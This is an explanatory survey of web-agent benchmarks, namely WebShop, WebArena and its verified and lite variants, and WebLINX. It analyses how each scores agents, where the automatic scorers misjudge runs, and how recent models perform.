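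The next table compares trained models with general-purpose models that received only instructions. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the 2025 paper, and those for the other general-purpose models come from Han and colleagues. The last column uses the earlier formula for failed attempts.

| Agent | Trained on WebShop? | Task score | Success rate | Average reward when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
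| GPT-4o | No | 31.8 | 23.7% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 42.5 | 35.9% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | 27.9 | 22.0% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 39.5 | 29.0% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 54.0 | 49.2% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Han and colleagues | Yes | 89.4 | 79.4% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues | Yes | 92.9 | 85.2% | 0.52 |

Surprisingly, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters beats Gemini 3.8 Flash by 30 points or more. Training on WebShop's own tasks accounts for much of this, but the general-purpose models also seem to fail in a different way (last column). When the trained models fail, they still get about half of the reward, so they are mostly buying products that nearly fit. The general-purpose models get about a tenth. Even the 2022 rule that buys the first result gets 0.40 when it fails, although in a different catalogue. Most likely, the general-purpose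 models often run out of steps before buying anything, which earns zero. If so, their success rates partly reflect the 15-step limit and their unfamiliarity with the shop, and understate how well they can match a product to a description.

*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an agent written advice drawn from its earlier attempts. Of 62 failed attempts, half ended with broadly the right product in the wrong size, colour or quantity, and 27% ran out of steps. In one attempt without the advice, the agent pressed "Buy Now" on a page where the button doesn't work, got an error message, and kept pressing it until it used up all 15 steps. With the advice, the agent got the same error, went back to the main product page, and bought the product for full reward.

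## WebArena: whole tasks on working copies of websites

WebShop has one kind of task and four types of page. In WebArena, an agent may have to delete reviews from an online store, post a question on a forum, add two people to a software project or compare travel times on a map. The websites run on real open-source software, so their menus and forms work as they would for a person.

Zhou and colleagues chose which kinds of sites to include by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They built one site for each of the four most prominent categories: shopping, forums, software development, and website content management, in this case for an online store.

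### The sites, the accounts and the reset

The table lists the sites, the account the agent uses on each, and how many of the 812 tasks take place there. The task counts come from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models trained to operate computers.

| Site | Content | The agent's account | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | About 90,000 products, running on the Magento store software | A customer with over 35 orders in two years | 187 |
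| Store management | Magento's administration pages, with sample data | An owner with full access | 182 |
| GitLab (software projects) | 300 code repositories | A maintainer of several popular projects | 180 |
| Map | OpenStreetMap, northeastern US only | None needed | 109 |
| Forum | 95 Reddit-style forums with 127,390 posts | A frequent poster | 106 |
| More than one site | | | 48 |

The agent also has a calculator, a scratchpad, user manuals for GitLab and the store software, and an offline copy of the English Wikipedia from May 2023. It can keep several tabs open, which helps when a task involves more than one site. In one such task, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, looks up their locations on the map, works out an efficient route between them, and adds the route to a file in a GitLab repository.

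The accounts have histories because many requests depend on past activity. To find out when the user last bought shampoo, for example, the agent has to look through past orders. The agent starts logged in and never encounters a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

Each site and its database sit in a Docker container, a self-contained software package that runs the same way on different computers. To undo an agent's changes, testers delete the container and start a fresh one from the original image, which takes a few seconds to a minute. Zhou and colleagues note that many tasks only read information and need no reset.

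### 812 tasks from 241 templates

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves. Each task had to take more than one or two actions, so opening the science forum was too simple, but posting a greeting there was acceptable. They also encouraged unusual requirements, such as "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one".

Each task is a template with its blanks filled in. In the last example, both site names fill blanks, and other names would produce other tasks. The 241 templates yield 812 tasks, an average of about 3.4 each.

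Tasks from the same template have similar wording but can differ in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" requires copying one code repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, takes many more steps. GPT-4 solved every task for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined.

According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, 374 of the tasks change something on a site, 325 ask for information, and 113 only require the agent to reach the right page.

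### How WebArena checks a result

When a task asks for information, the scorer compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer. Two people worked out each reference answer separately, and a third settled any disagreement. Zhou and colleagues use three rules for the comparison:

- *exact_match* accepts only an answer identical to the reference. One task asks which customer has cancelled the most orders, and the reference is "Samantha Jones". By this rule, "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails.
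- *must_include* accepts any answer that contains the reference. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The answer has to contain "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", in any wording. An agent that listed ten customers, including Sean Miller, would also pass.
- *fuzzy_match* asks GPT-4 whether the answer means the same as the reference. One task compares walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh. GPT-4 can accept "2:58" for "2h58min", and can reject an answer that swaps the walking and driving times. A partly correct answer gets no credit.

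Only 82 tasks need GPT-4's judgment, and in 49 of them the answer is a date or a length of time. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 39.

When a task requires changing a website, a program inspects the site afterwards. One task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York City. The program finds the agent's latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc", the name of the right forum. It then checks that the post's text contains "a car in NYC".

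WebArena tests for functional correctness, so the agent can pass whether it reaches the posting form through the menu or by typing the address.

However, the check covers only what its author thought to test. A post offering to sell "a car in NYC" would also pass, even though it doesn't ask a question. For tasks that only require reaching a page, the program may compare the final web address with the expected one.

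### The 2023 results

GPT-4, the best model in the original study, succeeded on 14.41% of the tasks. The human success rate was 78.24%.

Zhou and colleagues measured human performance by giving five computer science graduate students 170 tasks, one from each of 170 templates. The students completed 133 of them and took 110 seconds per task on average. In about half of the failures, they misread the task or left it incomplete, such as by giving a distance when the question asked for a travel time or by leaving out an email address. The other failures were more serious errors.

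With 170 tasks, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The students also had relevant expertise. Zhou and colleagues note that an average user may not know that a merge request is a proposed change to a project's code.

#### The hint about impossible tasks

Some WebArena tasks are impossible. One asks for the shop's phone number, which the site doesn't give, so the correct response is "N/A". The agent can't ask what to do instead because the user speaks only once.

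Zhou and colleagues tested models with and without an instruction to answer "N/A" if a task seemed impossible. GPT-4 scored 14.41% without the instruction and 11.70% with it.

The published percentages reveal how many impossible tasks there are. The success rates on these tasks include 77.78%, 58.33% and 8.33%, which are 28, 21 and 3 thirty-sixths. If there are 36 impossible tasks, 776 possible ones remain, and GPT-4's 8.63% on those is 67 tasks. The overall score with the hint should then be

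$$\frac{67 + 28}{812} = 11.70\%,$$

which matches the published figure. A total of 72 impossible tasks would not fit.

The next table converts the percentages into numbers of tasks. All the models in it wrote out their reasoning before each action.

| Agent | Hint | Possible tasks solved (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognised (of 36) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
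| GPT-4 | No | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |
| Always answers "N/A" | | 0 | 36 | 4.43% |

With the hint, GPT-4 recognised 12 more impossible tasks but completed 34 fewer possible ones. It wrongly declared 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible. GPT-3.5 got 21 more tasks right with the hint, but 18 of those were impossible tasks, so it was barely better at using websites.

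An agent that ignored the websites and always answered "N/A" would score 4.43%. Google's text-bison-001 scored 5.05% with the hint, which is only five more tasks. Low scores on WebArena are therefore hard to interpret without separate figures for possible and impossible tasks. This matters less for agents that now score above 70%.

### Successes that the scorer misses

WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks that makes repeated testing cheaper. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 on all 165 tasks and reviewed every run that the automatic scorer had marked as a failure. They changed a failure to a success only if the website's state, the screenshots or the answer showed that the agent had met the requirements.

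The agent's memory component compared the page before and after each action and kept notes on progress. In half of the tests, the agent also received a written guide to useful routes through the site.

| Set-up | Step limit | Automatic score | After human review | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 29.70% | 35.15% | 5.45 |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 29.70% | 36.97% | 7.27 |
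| Memory | 25 | 26.06% | 34.55% | 8.49 |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 30.91% | 38.18% | 7.27 |

Common reasons for wrongly marking a run as a failure were an answer in an unexpected format, a change to the site that the final check missed, and an invalid stop command after a correct result. In one run, the agent worked out that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, but wrote its final command incorrectly. Whether to count such a run as a success is partly a matter of judgment, since the agent had the answer but never delivered it properly.

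In another run, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report and stopped without running the report. It noted substantial progress, but the reviewers left this result marked as a failure.

Between 8% and 11% of the recorded failures turned out to be successes. The same share would add only two or three percentage points to the score of an agent that already succeeds 74% of the time, because it has fewer failures to correct. But the share might well be larger for such an agent, since better agents make fewer real mistakes and scoring errors could account for more of their remaining failures.

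Even the corrected scores are low for a 2026 model, and the way this agent worked probably explains much of that. In the best of the four tests, 102 failures remained after review, and in 32 of them the main problem was that the agent scrolled up and down without finding anything new. Raising the step limit didn't reliably help. Without the guide, the automatic score was lower with 25 steps than with 15, although Gan and colleagues ran each test only once. They also found at least one task in which changes from an earlier run may have carried over, which resets should prevent.

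### Successes that the scorer should have rejected

The human review by Gan and colleagues covered only failures, so it could raise scores but not lower them. If the scorer had passed an agent that did the task wrongly, the mistake stayed in both columns of the table.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scorers with human judgments of the same runs and found that rule-based scorers, which apply fixed checks like WebArena's, can miss successful runs. The AgentRewardBench leaderboard, maintained by McGill NLP, a research group at McGill University, suggests that these scorers also pass some failed runs. It lists rule-based scoring at 83.8% overall and apparently 79% on WebArena. These figures appear to be precision, the share of passed runs that people also judged successful. If so, about one in five passes on WebArena was wrong.

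Errors of this size could cancel out the gains from the human review. In the best of the four tests of GPT 5.5, the scorer passed 51 runs, and the review added 12. If 21% of the 51 passes were wrong, removing them would lower the corrected score by about 11, to 52. This is only an illustration, because the precision figure comes from other agents, but it shows why the corrected scores aren't necessarily closer to the truth.

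### What WebArena-Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 812 tasks. It kept the websites but rewrote ambiguous instructions, fixed checks that didn't match their tasks, and replaced the rules for comparing answers. For the one agent tested, these changes reduced the number of successes wrongly marked as failures by about 11%.

The agent now has to answer in a fixed format, with separate fields for the kind of task (finding information, changing something or reaching a page), the outcome and any information the user requested. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, an agent reports the number of successful orders for each month from January to May 2023, writing some months in full and abbreviating others. The scorer converts the month names to one form before comparing them with the reference, so the agent passes.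 The comparison no longer requires GPT-4, and the scorer gives the same result every time.

The new format also prevents some false successes. According to ServiceNow, the original benchmark could pass an agent that had to find some data but only opened the page containing it, because the benchmark checked only whether the agent had reached the page. The revised scorer fails this agent because the agent reports the wrong kind of task.

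More specific codes, such as "not found" or "permission denied", replace "N/A" for impossible tasks. An agent that always gives the same code would therefore probably score less than 4.43%.

The revised scorer checks what the agent did by reading a recording of the traffic between the browser and the website. For the task "Open my todos page", it looks for a visit to the address of GitLab's to-do list. Researchers can keep these recordings and rescore old runs without starting the websites.

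This method makes the score depend more on how the agent completes the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that *WebArena* originally inspected the site's final state, while the new check requires a specific request from the browser. The paper's system can operate a site through its programming interface instead of its pages, so it could make the right change and still fail the check. The paper therefore uses the revised instructions with its own scorer.

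The fixed format can also cause failures that have little to do with using a website. An agent gets no credit if it does everything else right but labels a search for information as navigation. ServiceNow argues that current models rarely struggle with the format.

Researchers also use WebArena-Verified Hard, a selection of harder tasks. It had 137 tasks in the paper by El hattami and colleagues, but the version ServiceNow distributes has 258, so two published scores on the "Hard" tasks may come from different sets of tasks.

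### The best current scores

The best agents now succeed on about 74% of the tasks in both versions. Scores on the original version come from Steel.dev's WebArena leaderboard, last updated in May 2026, and the *NorthCUA Technical Report* of November 2026. Scores on the verified version come from the same report.

| Version | Agent | Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WebTactix | DeepSeek v3.2 as part of a larger system | 74.3% |
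| Original, with some answers and checks corrected | Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | A model trained to operate computers | 73.6% |
| Verified | NorthCUA-Pro | A model trained to operate computers, using screenshots, the DOM and browser tools | 73.9% |
| Verified | GPT-6 Astra | A general-purpose model, tested by NorthCUA's developers | 71.6% |
| Verified | Kimi-K3 | A general-purpose model, tested by another developer, Nex-AGI | 71.6% |
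| Verified | Claude Fable 5 | A general-purpose model, tested by the developers of Qwen | 71.3% |

The step limits behind these scores differ or are unclear. Steel.dev warns that the limit affects results but doesn't list it for each agent. NorthCUA-Pro's longest successful attempt took 93 decisions, and one decision can include several actions, so its limit was well above the 30 actions of the original study. Its median successful attempt took ten decisions.

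Differences of two or three points in this table mean little. NorthCUA-Pro's result comes from a single run, in which it completed 600 of the 812 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the margin of error would be about three points either way. They aren't fully independent, because an agent that can do one task from a template can often do the others. In the extreme case where all the tasks from a template succeed or fail together, there would be only 241 independent results, and the margin would be between five and six points.

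The scores are close to the human score of 78.24%, but the comparison is rough. The students attempted one task from each of 170 templates, with the original instructions and checks, so their result doesn't measure how they would do on the corrected tasks.

#### The software around the model

The same model can score very differently depending on how it sees and operates the pages. Steel.dev lists GPT-4o at 13.05% with a simple prompt and 54.6% inside an agent called WebOperator.

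Newer models show the same effect. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna on 100 randomly chosen tasks from WebArena-Verified. Three browser agents built on this model averaged 54.7%, while an agent that could also search the web and read pages as clean text reached 74.0%. This 19-point difference is much larger than the gaps between the leading models. The agent with the extra tools often looked at the same page both in the browser and as clean text, to find something missing from one version or to check that it had seen everything. This took about seven times as much input text per call to the model.

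Some researchers change the scoring as well. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a WebArena test in which five GPT-4.1 judges voted on whether answers were correct, and the agent received extra instructions for each category of site. Such a score measures something different from a score under the original rules.

#### Tasks that involve several sites

NorthCUA-Pro completed 583 of the 764 tasks that involve only one site (76.3%) but only 17 of the 48 that involve more than one (35.4%). On single-site tasks, its success rate ranged from 71% for the map to 84% for the forum.

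The greater length of these tasks probably explains only part of the drop. If a two-site task were just two single-site tasks in a row, an agent that succeeds on 76.3% of single-site tasks would complete both about 58% of the time. Carrying information from one site to the other seems to add difficulty, although the individual parts may also be harder than the average single-site task.

The overall score barely reflects this weakness, because multi-site tasks make up only 6% of the benchmark. For someone who wants an agent to research a purchase on several sites and write up the results, the multi-site score of 35.4% is more informative than the overall score of 73.9%.

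### Familiar sites and new ones

WebArena's many tasks cover only a few sites. The shop and the store management pages both run on Magento, so about 45% of the tasks test how well an agent uses one company's software. An agent that succeeds on 74% of WebArena's tasks may therefore have a different success rate on similar tasks on other websites.

WebArena's sites are the same for everyone, and researchers have worked with them since 2023. Developers can find where an agent fails and add instructions that fix the problem. This can raise the benchmark score without making the agent any better at navigating an unfamiliar site.

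Gan and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 guides with specific instructions. For example, the instructions for finding the best-selling products were to open "Reports", then "Bestsellers", set the period to "Month", and enter the dates. When allowed 25 steps, the agent solved 20 tasks with the guide that it had failed without it, and its average number of actions on those tasks fell from 15.0 to 8.9. It also failed 14 tasks that it had solved without the guide, so the net gain was small and could be due to chance. Some guides were incomplete and led the agent to the wrong page. A store with different software would need a different guide.

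Training on WebArena's own tasks, as Wei and colleagues did, can have a similar effect. It is a legitimate way to study training methods, but the agent learns the layout of the sites it will be tested on.

Templates make the problem worse. If the training set includes a request to fork one repository and the test set includes a request to fork another, the agent only has to repeat the same procedure with a different repository name. Researchers would have to keep all the tasks from a template on the same side of the split to test whether an agent can handle new kinds of requests, and keep entire sites out of training to test whether it can handle new websites.

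The tasks and reference answers are also public, so a high-scoring model's general training data may have included them.

Another way to test for broader ability is to use more sites. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, covering areas such as travel, design and business operations, and some tasks involve audio or video. In its November 2026 results, the best agents were two coding agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded on 62.3% of the tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

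These results suggest that current agents can operate a wide range of web applications, including many that WebArena doesn't contain. The tasks are different and may be harder, so the lower score doesn't directly measure how much worse agents do on unfamiliar sites. The score also depends on the software around the model; the best result with a simpler agent program was 30.3%.

WebArena's sites are also more reliable than many real ones because they run on the tester's own computers, so pages rarely fail to load and layouts don't change unexpectedly. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues simulated common website failures on three benchmarks, including WebArena, and success rates fell significantly. Training a small model on examples of recovering from such failures raised its recovery rate by 88.9% relative to its starting level. The original benchmark gives agents little chance to show this skill,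 which they would need on the live web.

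## WebLINX: recorded conversations on real websites

In WebLINX, the user may begin with "Hello", ask for a website, then ask for something on it, and change the request halfway through. A WebArena agent, by contrast, receives its whole task in one message.

### Eight annotators in pairs

A data-labelling company supplied Lù and colleagues with eight trained annotators, who worked in pairs. One annotator, the *instructor*, played the user and typed requests into a Zoom chat. The other, the *navigator*, played the assistant and operated a Chrome browser while sharing the screen. Both kept their cameras and microphones off, so the instructor could communicate only by typing. A browser extension saved a screenshot and the page's DOM at each action.

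The guidelines called for instructors to be creative, with tasks ranging from submitting one form to holding long conversations with changing topics. Instructors could start with a vague request, in which case the navigator had to ask for the missing details. Instructors could also interrupt or change their minds. Everyone had to stop just before any action with real consequences, such as booking a table or buying a ticket, so WebLINX covers searching for a flight but not paying for it.

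The pairs made 2,337 recordings on 155 websites, including shops, booking services, email, news and social networks. On average, a recording contains 43 actions and messages and cost $2.58 in pay.

Afterwards, the annotators deleted unnecessary actions and corrected typing errors. This makes the recordings cleaner training examples but also removes many of the detours of ordinary browsing. As a result, the training data probably includes few cases of someone making a mistake and recovering from it.

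### Part of a conversation

One recording begins with a "Hello" from the instructor and a "Hi" from the navigator. The instructor asks for the Encyclopedia website, and the navigator answers "Yes, sure" and opens it. The instructor then writes "Search for biotechnology", and the navigator clicks the search box. These seven entries include three messages from the instructor, two replies from the navigator, and two browser actions.

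Recordings average about 17 chat messages, counting both the user and the navigator. The percentages published for 100 test recordings on familiar sites fit a total of 603 scored navigator messages, or about six per recording. This is a minimum because the test leaves out some entries, so the user probably writes at most 11 of the 17. If the speakers took turns, the user would write about eight. On these assumptions, roughly 20,000 to 25,000 of the dataset's entries are user messages.

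### Why WebLINX has no task success rate

Lù and colleagues reject task success rate as a metric because the user's objective is not fully defined at the start and evolves during the conversation. This is a good reason not to judge an agent by the first message alone, but it doesn't rule out judging success later.

A complete recording includes everything the user asked for, so someone could read the conversation, write down what the user finally wanted, and check whether the agent achieved it. A check at the end would miss some requests along the way, such as sharing a link in the chat, and would have to ignore any request the user withdrew.

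Checking each request separately avoids both problems. In the encyclopedia conversation, the first request succeeds if the right site is open, and the second succeeds if the results for "biotechnology" appear. Neither check depends on what the user asks next. This would give a success rate per user turn.

The larger obstacle is that WebLINX is static, so an agent's actions produce no page to check. Requiring every predicted step in a request to match the recording would again fail an agent that takes a different valid route.

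Conversation adds another difficulty, because people respond to what they see. An instructor who sees a list of flights might ask the navigator to filter for Japan Airlines. If an agent on a live site had reached a page without that filter, the recorded message would make no sense. Measuring success over a whole conversation therefore requires a website that responds and a user who can adapt. Scoring takes more work when the goal evolves, but it is still possible.

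*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) describes NeXUI, a recent benchmark that does check results on recorded pages. It has 225 tasks for agents that assist blind and visually impaired people, each with conditions on the final state, such as the value of a field. In 43 tasks, the agent has to stop and ask before an important action, so an agent that fills in a payment form and pauses before pressing the last button succeeds. This rule would suit WebLINX, whose recordings stop at the same point.

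However, NeXUI's agents can advance only by following the recorded path, so a valid alternative route fails. Each task also has a single goal, stated at the start.

### How WebLINX scores a step

WebLINX compares each action that a model predicts with the navigator's action at the same point. The first measure is *intent match*, which is 1 if the model chose the right kind of action and 0 otherwise. If the navigator clicked and the model predicts a chat message, the whole step scores zero. If the kind of action is right, the score depends on the details:

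| Action | Score when the kind of action is right |
|---|---|
| Click an element or submit a form | Overlap between the predicted and recorded elements |
| Send a chat message | Similarity between the two texts |
| Open a web address | Similarity between the two addresses |
| Type text into a page | Element overlap multiplied by text similarity |

#### Elements

Every element occupies a rectangle on the page, called its bounding box. WebLINX divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover, a measure called *intersection over union*, or IoU:

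$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } (B_{\text{predicted}} \cap B_{\text{recorded}})}{\text{area of } (B_{\text{predicted}} \cup B_{\text{recorded}})}.$$

Suppose both boxes have width $w$ and height $h$, but the predicted one lies half a width to the right. They share an area of $\tfrac{1}{2}wh$ and together cover $\tfrac{3}{2}wh$, so the click scores

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}wh}{\tfrac{3}{2}wh} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

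The measure gives partial credit, but a click on a real page usually either activates the right thing or doesn't. The measure can also penalise a click that would have worked. If a 20-by-20-pixel icon sits inside a 100-by-40-pixel button, clicking the icon normally presses the button. But if the recorded target is the button and the model selects the icon, the score is $400/4000 = 0.1$.

#### Text and addresses

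For text, WebLINX uses *chrF*, which compares runs of one to six characters. It calculates the share of predicted runs that appear in the recorded text and the share of recorded runs that appear in the prediction, then combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

In one recording, the user asks for a link and the navigator writes "Alright." A trained model predicts "Okay." The two replies mean the same thing, but chrF is case-sensitive, so the only character the replies share is the full stop, and the score is about 0.03.

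*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests replies to a fixed conversation, but avoids this problem by judging what a reply means. The user books a medical check-up, returns weeks after the appointment, and asks how to plan the evening. A language model then judges whether the advice is acceptable under written criteria, and must support each judgment with a quotation from the reply. "Okay" and "Alright" could get the same score under such criteria, although the judging model can make mistakes.

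For web addresses, WebLINX compares segments instead of characters. The address of the flights page on the travel site Kayak has two segments, the site's name and "flights". A model that opens Kayak's home page instead predicts only the first segment. Its precision is 1 and its recall is ½, so its F1 score, which combines them, is ⅔.

#### Typed text and the average

When a model types text into a page, WebLINX multiplies the element score by the text score, so the model needs both the right box and the right text to score well. In a test on Google's sign-in page, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, chose the password box but entered the email address. Its element score was high, but the wrong text made the product low.

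The *overall score* is the average over all steps, usually multiplied by 100, so a reply of "Alright" counts as much as the click that selects the right flight.

A sensible action can still score zero in WebLINX. When the navigator clicked the encyclopedia's search box, GPT-4V predicted typing "biotechnology" into the same box. On the real site, this would have put the model a step ahead of the navigator, but it scored zero because typing and clicking are different kinds of action.

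### What people score

Even people fall far short of 100 on these measures. Lù and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the next action at 134 points in the recordings, then compared each person's choice with the most similar choice by anyone else, including the original navigator.

| | Intent match | Element score | Text score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original navigator | 95.5 | 56.2 | 40.2 | 48.1 |
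| Average of the three annotators | 92.8 | 58.4 | 36.2 | 46.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on WebLINX | 91.0 | 28.4 | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4V, not trained on WebLINX | 54.5 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 15.0 |

The navigator scored only 48.1, even though the comparison used the best match among three alternatives. The normal test uses a single reference, which could not have raised the score and would probably have lowered it. People often agree on the type of the next action but choose different elements or words.

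The maximum for the whole benchmark is probably higher than 48, because these 134 steps seem harder than average. Llama-2-13B scored 38.0 on the full set of recordings they came from but only 31.5 on these steps, even with extra reference actions that could only raise its score. The models' scores as a share of the navigator's are more informative, at 65% for Llama and 31% for GPT-4V.

The table also shows that the trained model's text score is close to the human annotators', but its element score is about half of theirs, so its main weakness is finding the right element on the page.

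### The 2024 results

Lù and colleagues tested 19 models. Some were *fine-tuned*, meaning they were trained further on WebLINX's 969 training recordings. The others were *zero-shot*, meaning they received only instructions. The table gives some of the overall scores. *Out of domain* refers to test recordings that differ from the training ones in some important way, usually because the websites are new.

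| Model | Set-up | Familiar sites | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA, 2.7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | Fine-tuned | 37.0 | 25.2 |
| Fuyu, 8 billion, with screenshots | Fine-tuned | 30.9 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuned | 30.8 | 21.2 |
| Flan-T5, 250 million | Fine-tuned | 20.9 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4V, with screenshots | Zero-shot | 12.9 | 10.4 |
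| GPT-4 Turbo | Zero-shot | 12.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | Zero-shot | 5.6 | 5.2 |

These models are now old, but their results still show that training on the recordings mattered far more than model size on this benchmark. Training raised Llama-2-13B's score from 5.6 to 37.0 on familiar sites, and a related model with about a fifth as many parameters did just as well after the same training.

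On the familiar sites, the smallest Flan-T5 had an intent match of 80.3%, eight points above GPT-4V. It scored this high because clicks and chat messages make up about 80% of the test steps, and it identified every one of them. But it never correctly predicted when to type text, open an address or submit a form. An agent with these limits could not search for a flight or write an email.

GPT-4V made real mistakes. When asked to open a sports programme from 4:15 in the morning, it clicked the one from 3:30. On a food delivery site, it tried to leave and reopen a window that already showed the setting it needed. The trained Llama got both right, but in another recording it clicked a heading that did nothing, where GPT-4V chose the correct button.

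### New websites and a user who cannot see the screen

WebLINX has four out-of-domain test sets, or *splits*. One contains new websites of kinds found in the training data, another contains new kinds of website, and a third contains websites from new geographic areas. In the fourth, the instructor can't see the navigator's screen. That split does not specifically test new websites, and it includes many of the same kinds of website as the training data.

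An average WebLINX page has 1,775 elements, too many for the 2,048-token inputs in these experiments. Lù and colleagues therefore use *dense markup ranking*. A small language model converts the current situation and each element into its own list of numbers. The ten elements whose lists are most similar to the situation's become the candidates, and the main model receives them with a shortened version of the page.

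This takes about 0.19 seconds per step, a fifth of the time the *Mind2Web* method needs, and finds the right element slightly less often. The last column of the next table shows how often the right element was among the ten candidates. The scores are for the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B.

| Test recordings | Overall | Element score | Text score | Right element among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
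| Familiar sites | 37.0 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 74% |
| New websites of familiar kinds | 27.0 | 24.2 | 28.7 | 53% |
| New geographic areas | 25.9 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 51% |
| User cannot see the screen | 25.0 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 60% |
| New kinds of website | 24.3 | 20.7 | 26.1 | 44% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that new kinds of website are the hardest. For example, they say a model that has learned to book a table can adapt to another restaurant but will struggle to book a medical appointment. The figures support a weaker claim. Scores fall by ten points on a new website of a familiar kind, and by less than three more on a new kind of website. For Sheared-LLaMA, the hardest split is the one in which the user can't see the screen.

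The ranker probably causes much of the drop on new sites. From familiar sites to the out-of-domain average, Llama's score on clicks fell by 35%, from 32.3 to 20.9, and the share of steps with the right element among the candidates fell by 30%, from 74% to 52%. When the candidates included the right element, the main model may have chosen almost as well on new sites as on familiar ones.

The ranker also affects the zero-shot results. It was trained on WebLINX recordings, and GPT-4V, like every other model that received text from the page, depended on the ranker's candidates. GPT-4V's lower score on new sites may therefore reflect the ranker's weakness on sites outside its training data.

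The split in which the instructor can't see the screen has the highest element score of the four out-of-domain splits and the lowest text score. The chat messages account for the low text score. Llama scored 27.9 on them, compared with 37 to 42 in the other three splits. An instructor who can't see the page may need the navigator to describe it, and a description is harder to match character by character than a short reply such as "Sure". These recordings are shorter, with 36 entries on average, because the instructor can't follow up on things that appear on the screen.

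A screen reader user would get some of this information from the page itself, so the split only roughly represents blind users, though it does resemble giving instructions to a voice assistant.

The models received a shortened conversation as well as a shortened page. Their input contained the user's first message, the last four, and the last five actions, with a limit of about 40 tokens per message. In one recording, the user gave the title of a post early on and the text later. Both GPT-4V and Llama left out the title. They may have failed to connect the two messages, or the title may no longer have been in the input. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can keep track of a long conversation.

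### How much comes from copying the annotators?

Fine-tuned models learn the navigators' habits as well as how to use websites. Navigators often acknowledge a request with "Alright" or "Sure" before acting, and Llama-2-13B learned to do the same. In the out-of-domain tests, when the navigator sent a message, Llama also chose to send one 99.9% of the time, compared with 13.3% for GPT-4V. When the navigator typed text into a page, the two models were nearly equal, at 62.1% and 64.3%.

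The effect on the overall score is large. The familiar-site test has 1,846 steps, including the 603 navigator messages. Llama averaged 43.5 on these messages and GPT-4V averaged 4.2, which adds

$$\frac{603}{1846} \times (43.5 - 4.2) \approx 12.8$$

points to Llama's lead. The whole lead is about 24 points, so chat messages account for just over half of it.

Without the messages, the scores would be about 34 for Llama and 17 for GPT-4V, so training on the recordings also taught Llama something about clicking and typing. Part of its advantage on these actions is habit, such as clicking a search box before typing in it.

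Predicting when to send a message may require little understanding of the conversation. The 250-million-parameter Flan-T5 separated messages from clicks perfectly on the familiar sites, which suggests the input contains a simple cue, perhaps that the user has just written something.

GPT-4V lost some points for errors of substance rather than style. When asked to share a link, it gave the wrong one in one case and refused to help in another. But in a third case, where the user wanted an email that mentioned a discount, the navigator asked who should receive it and GPT-4V asked for details of the discount. Lù and colleagues consider both questions valid, but only a question that resembles the recorded one scores well on chrF.

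The out-of-domain splits hold out websites and situations but not annotators, so models can still benefit from copying the annotators' wording. With only eight annotators, the same people probably wrote messages for both training and testing. A fairer test of conversational ability would hold out some annotators or judge replies by their meaning.

### Version 1.1 and later results

Lù and colleagues later released WebLINX 1.1 for use with the BrowserGym software. It removes a few recordings, adds actions such as switching tabs, and substantially changes which steps count. The familiar-site test now has 2,650 steps, up from 1,846. Researchers are supposed to label results on the new version separately, and a higher score on one version than on the other is not evidence of progress.

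Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.7 on version 1.1, the best result among the zero-shot models that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues tested in 2024. In *LineRetriever*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) got 13.9 with GPT-4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither model is close to the current best, and neither agent was trained on the recordings. If the annotators' habits still affect scores as much in version 1.1, even an excellent assistant would lose many points for acting on a request without first saying "Alright". A low zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't follow a conversation or use a website.

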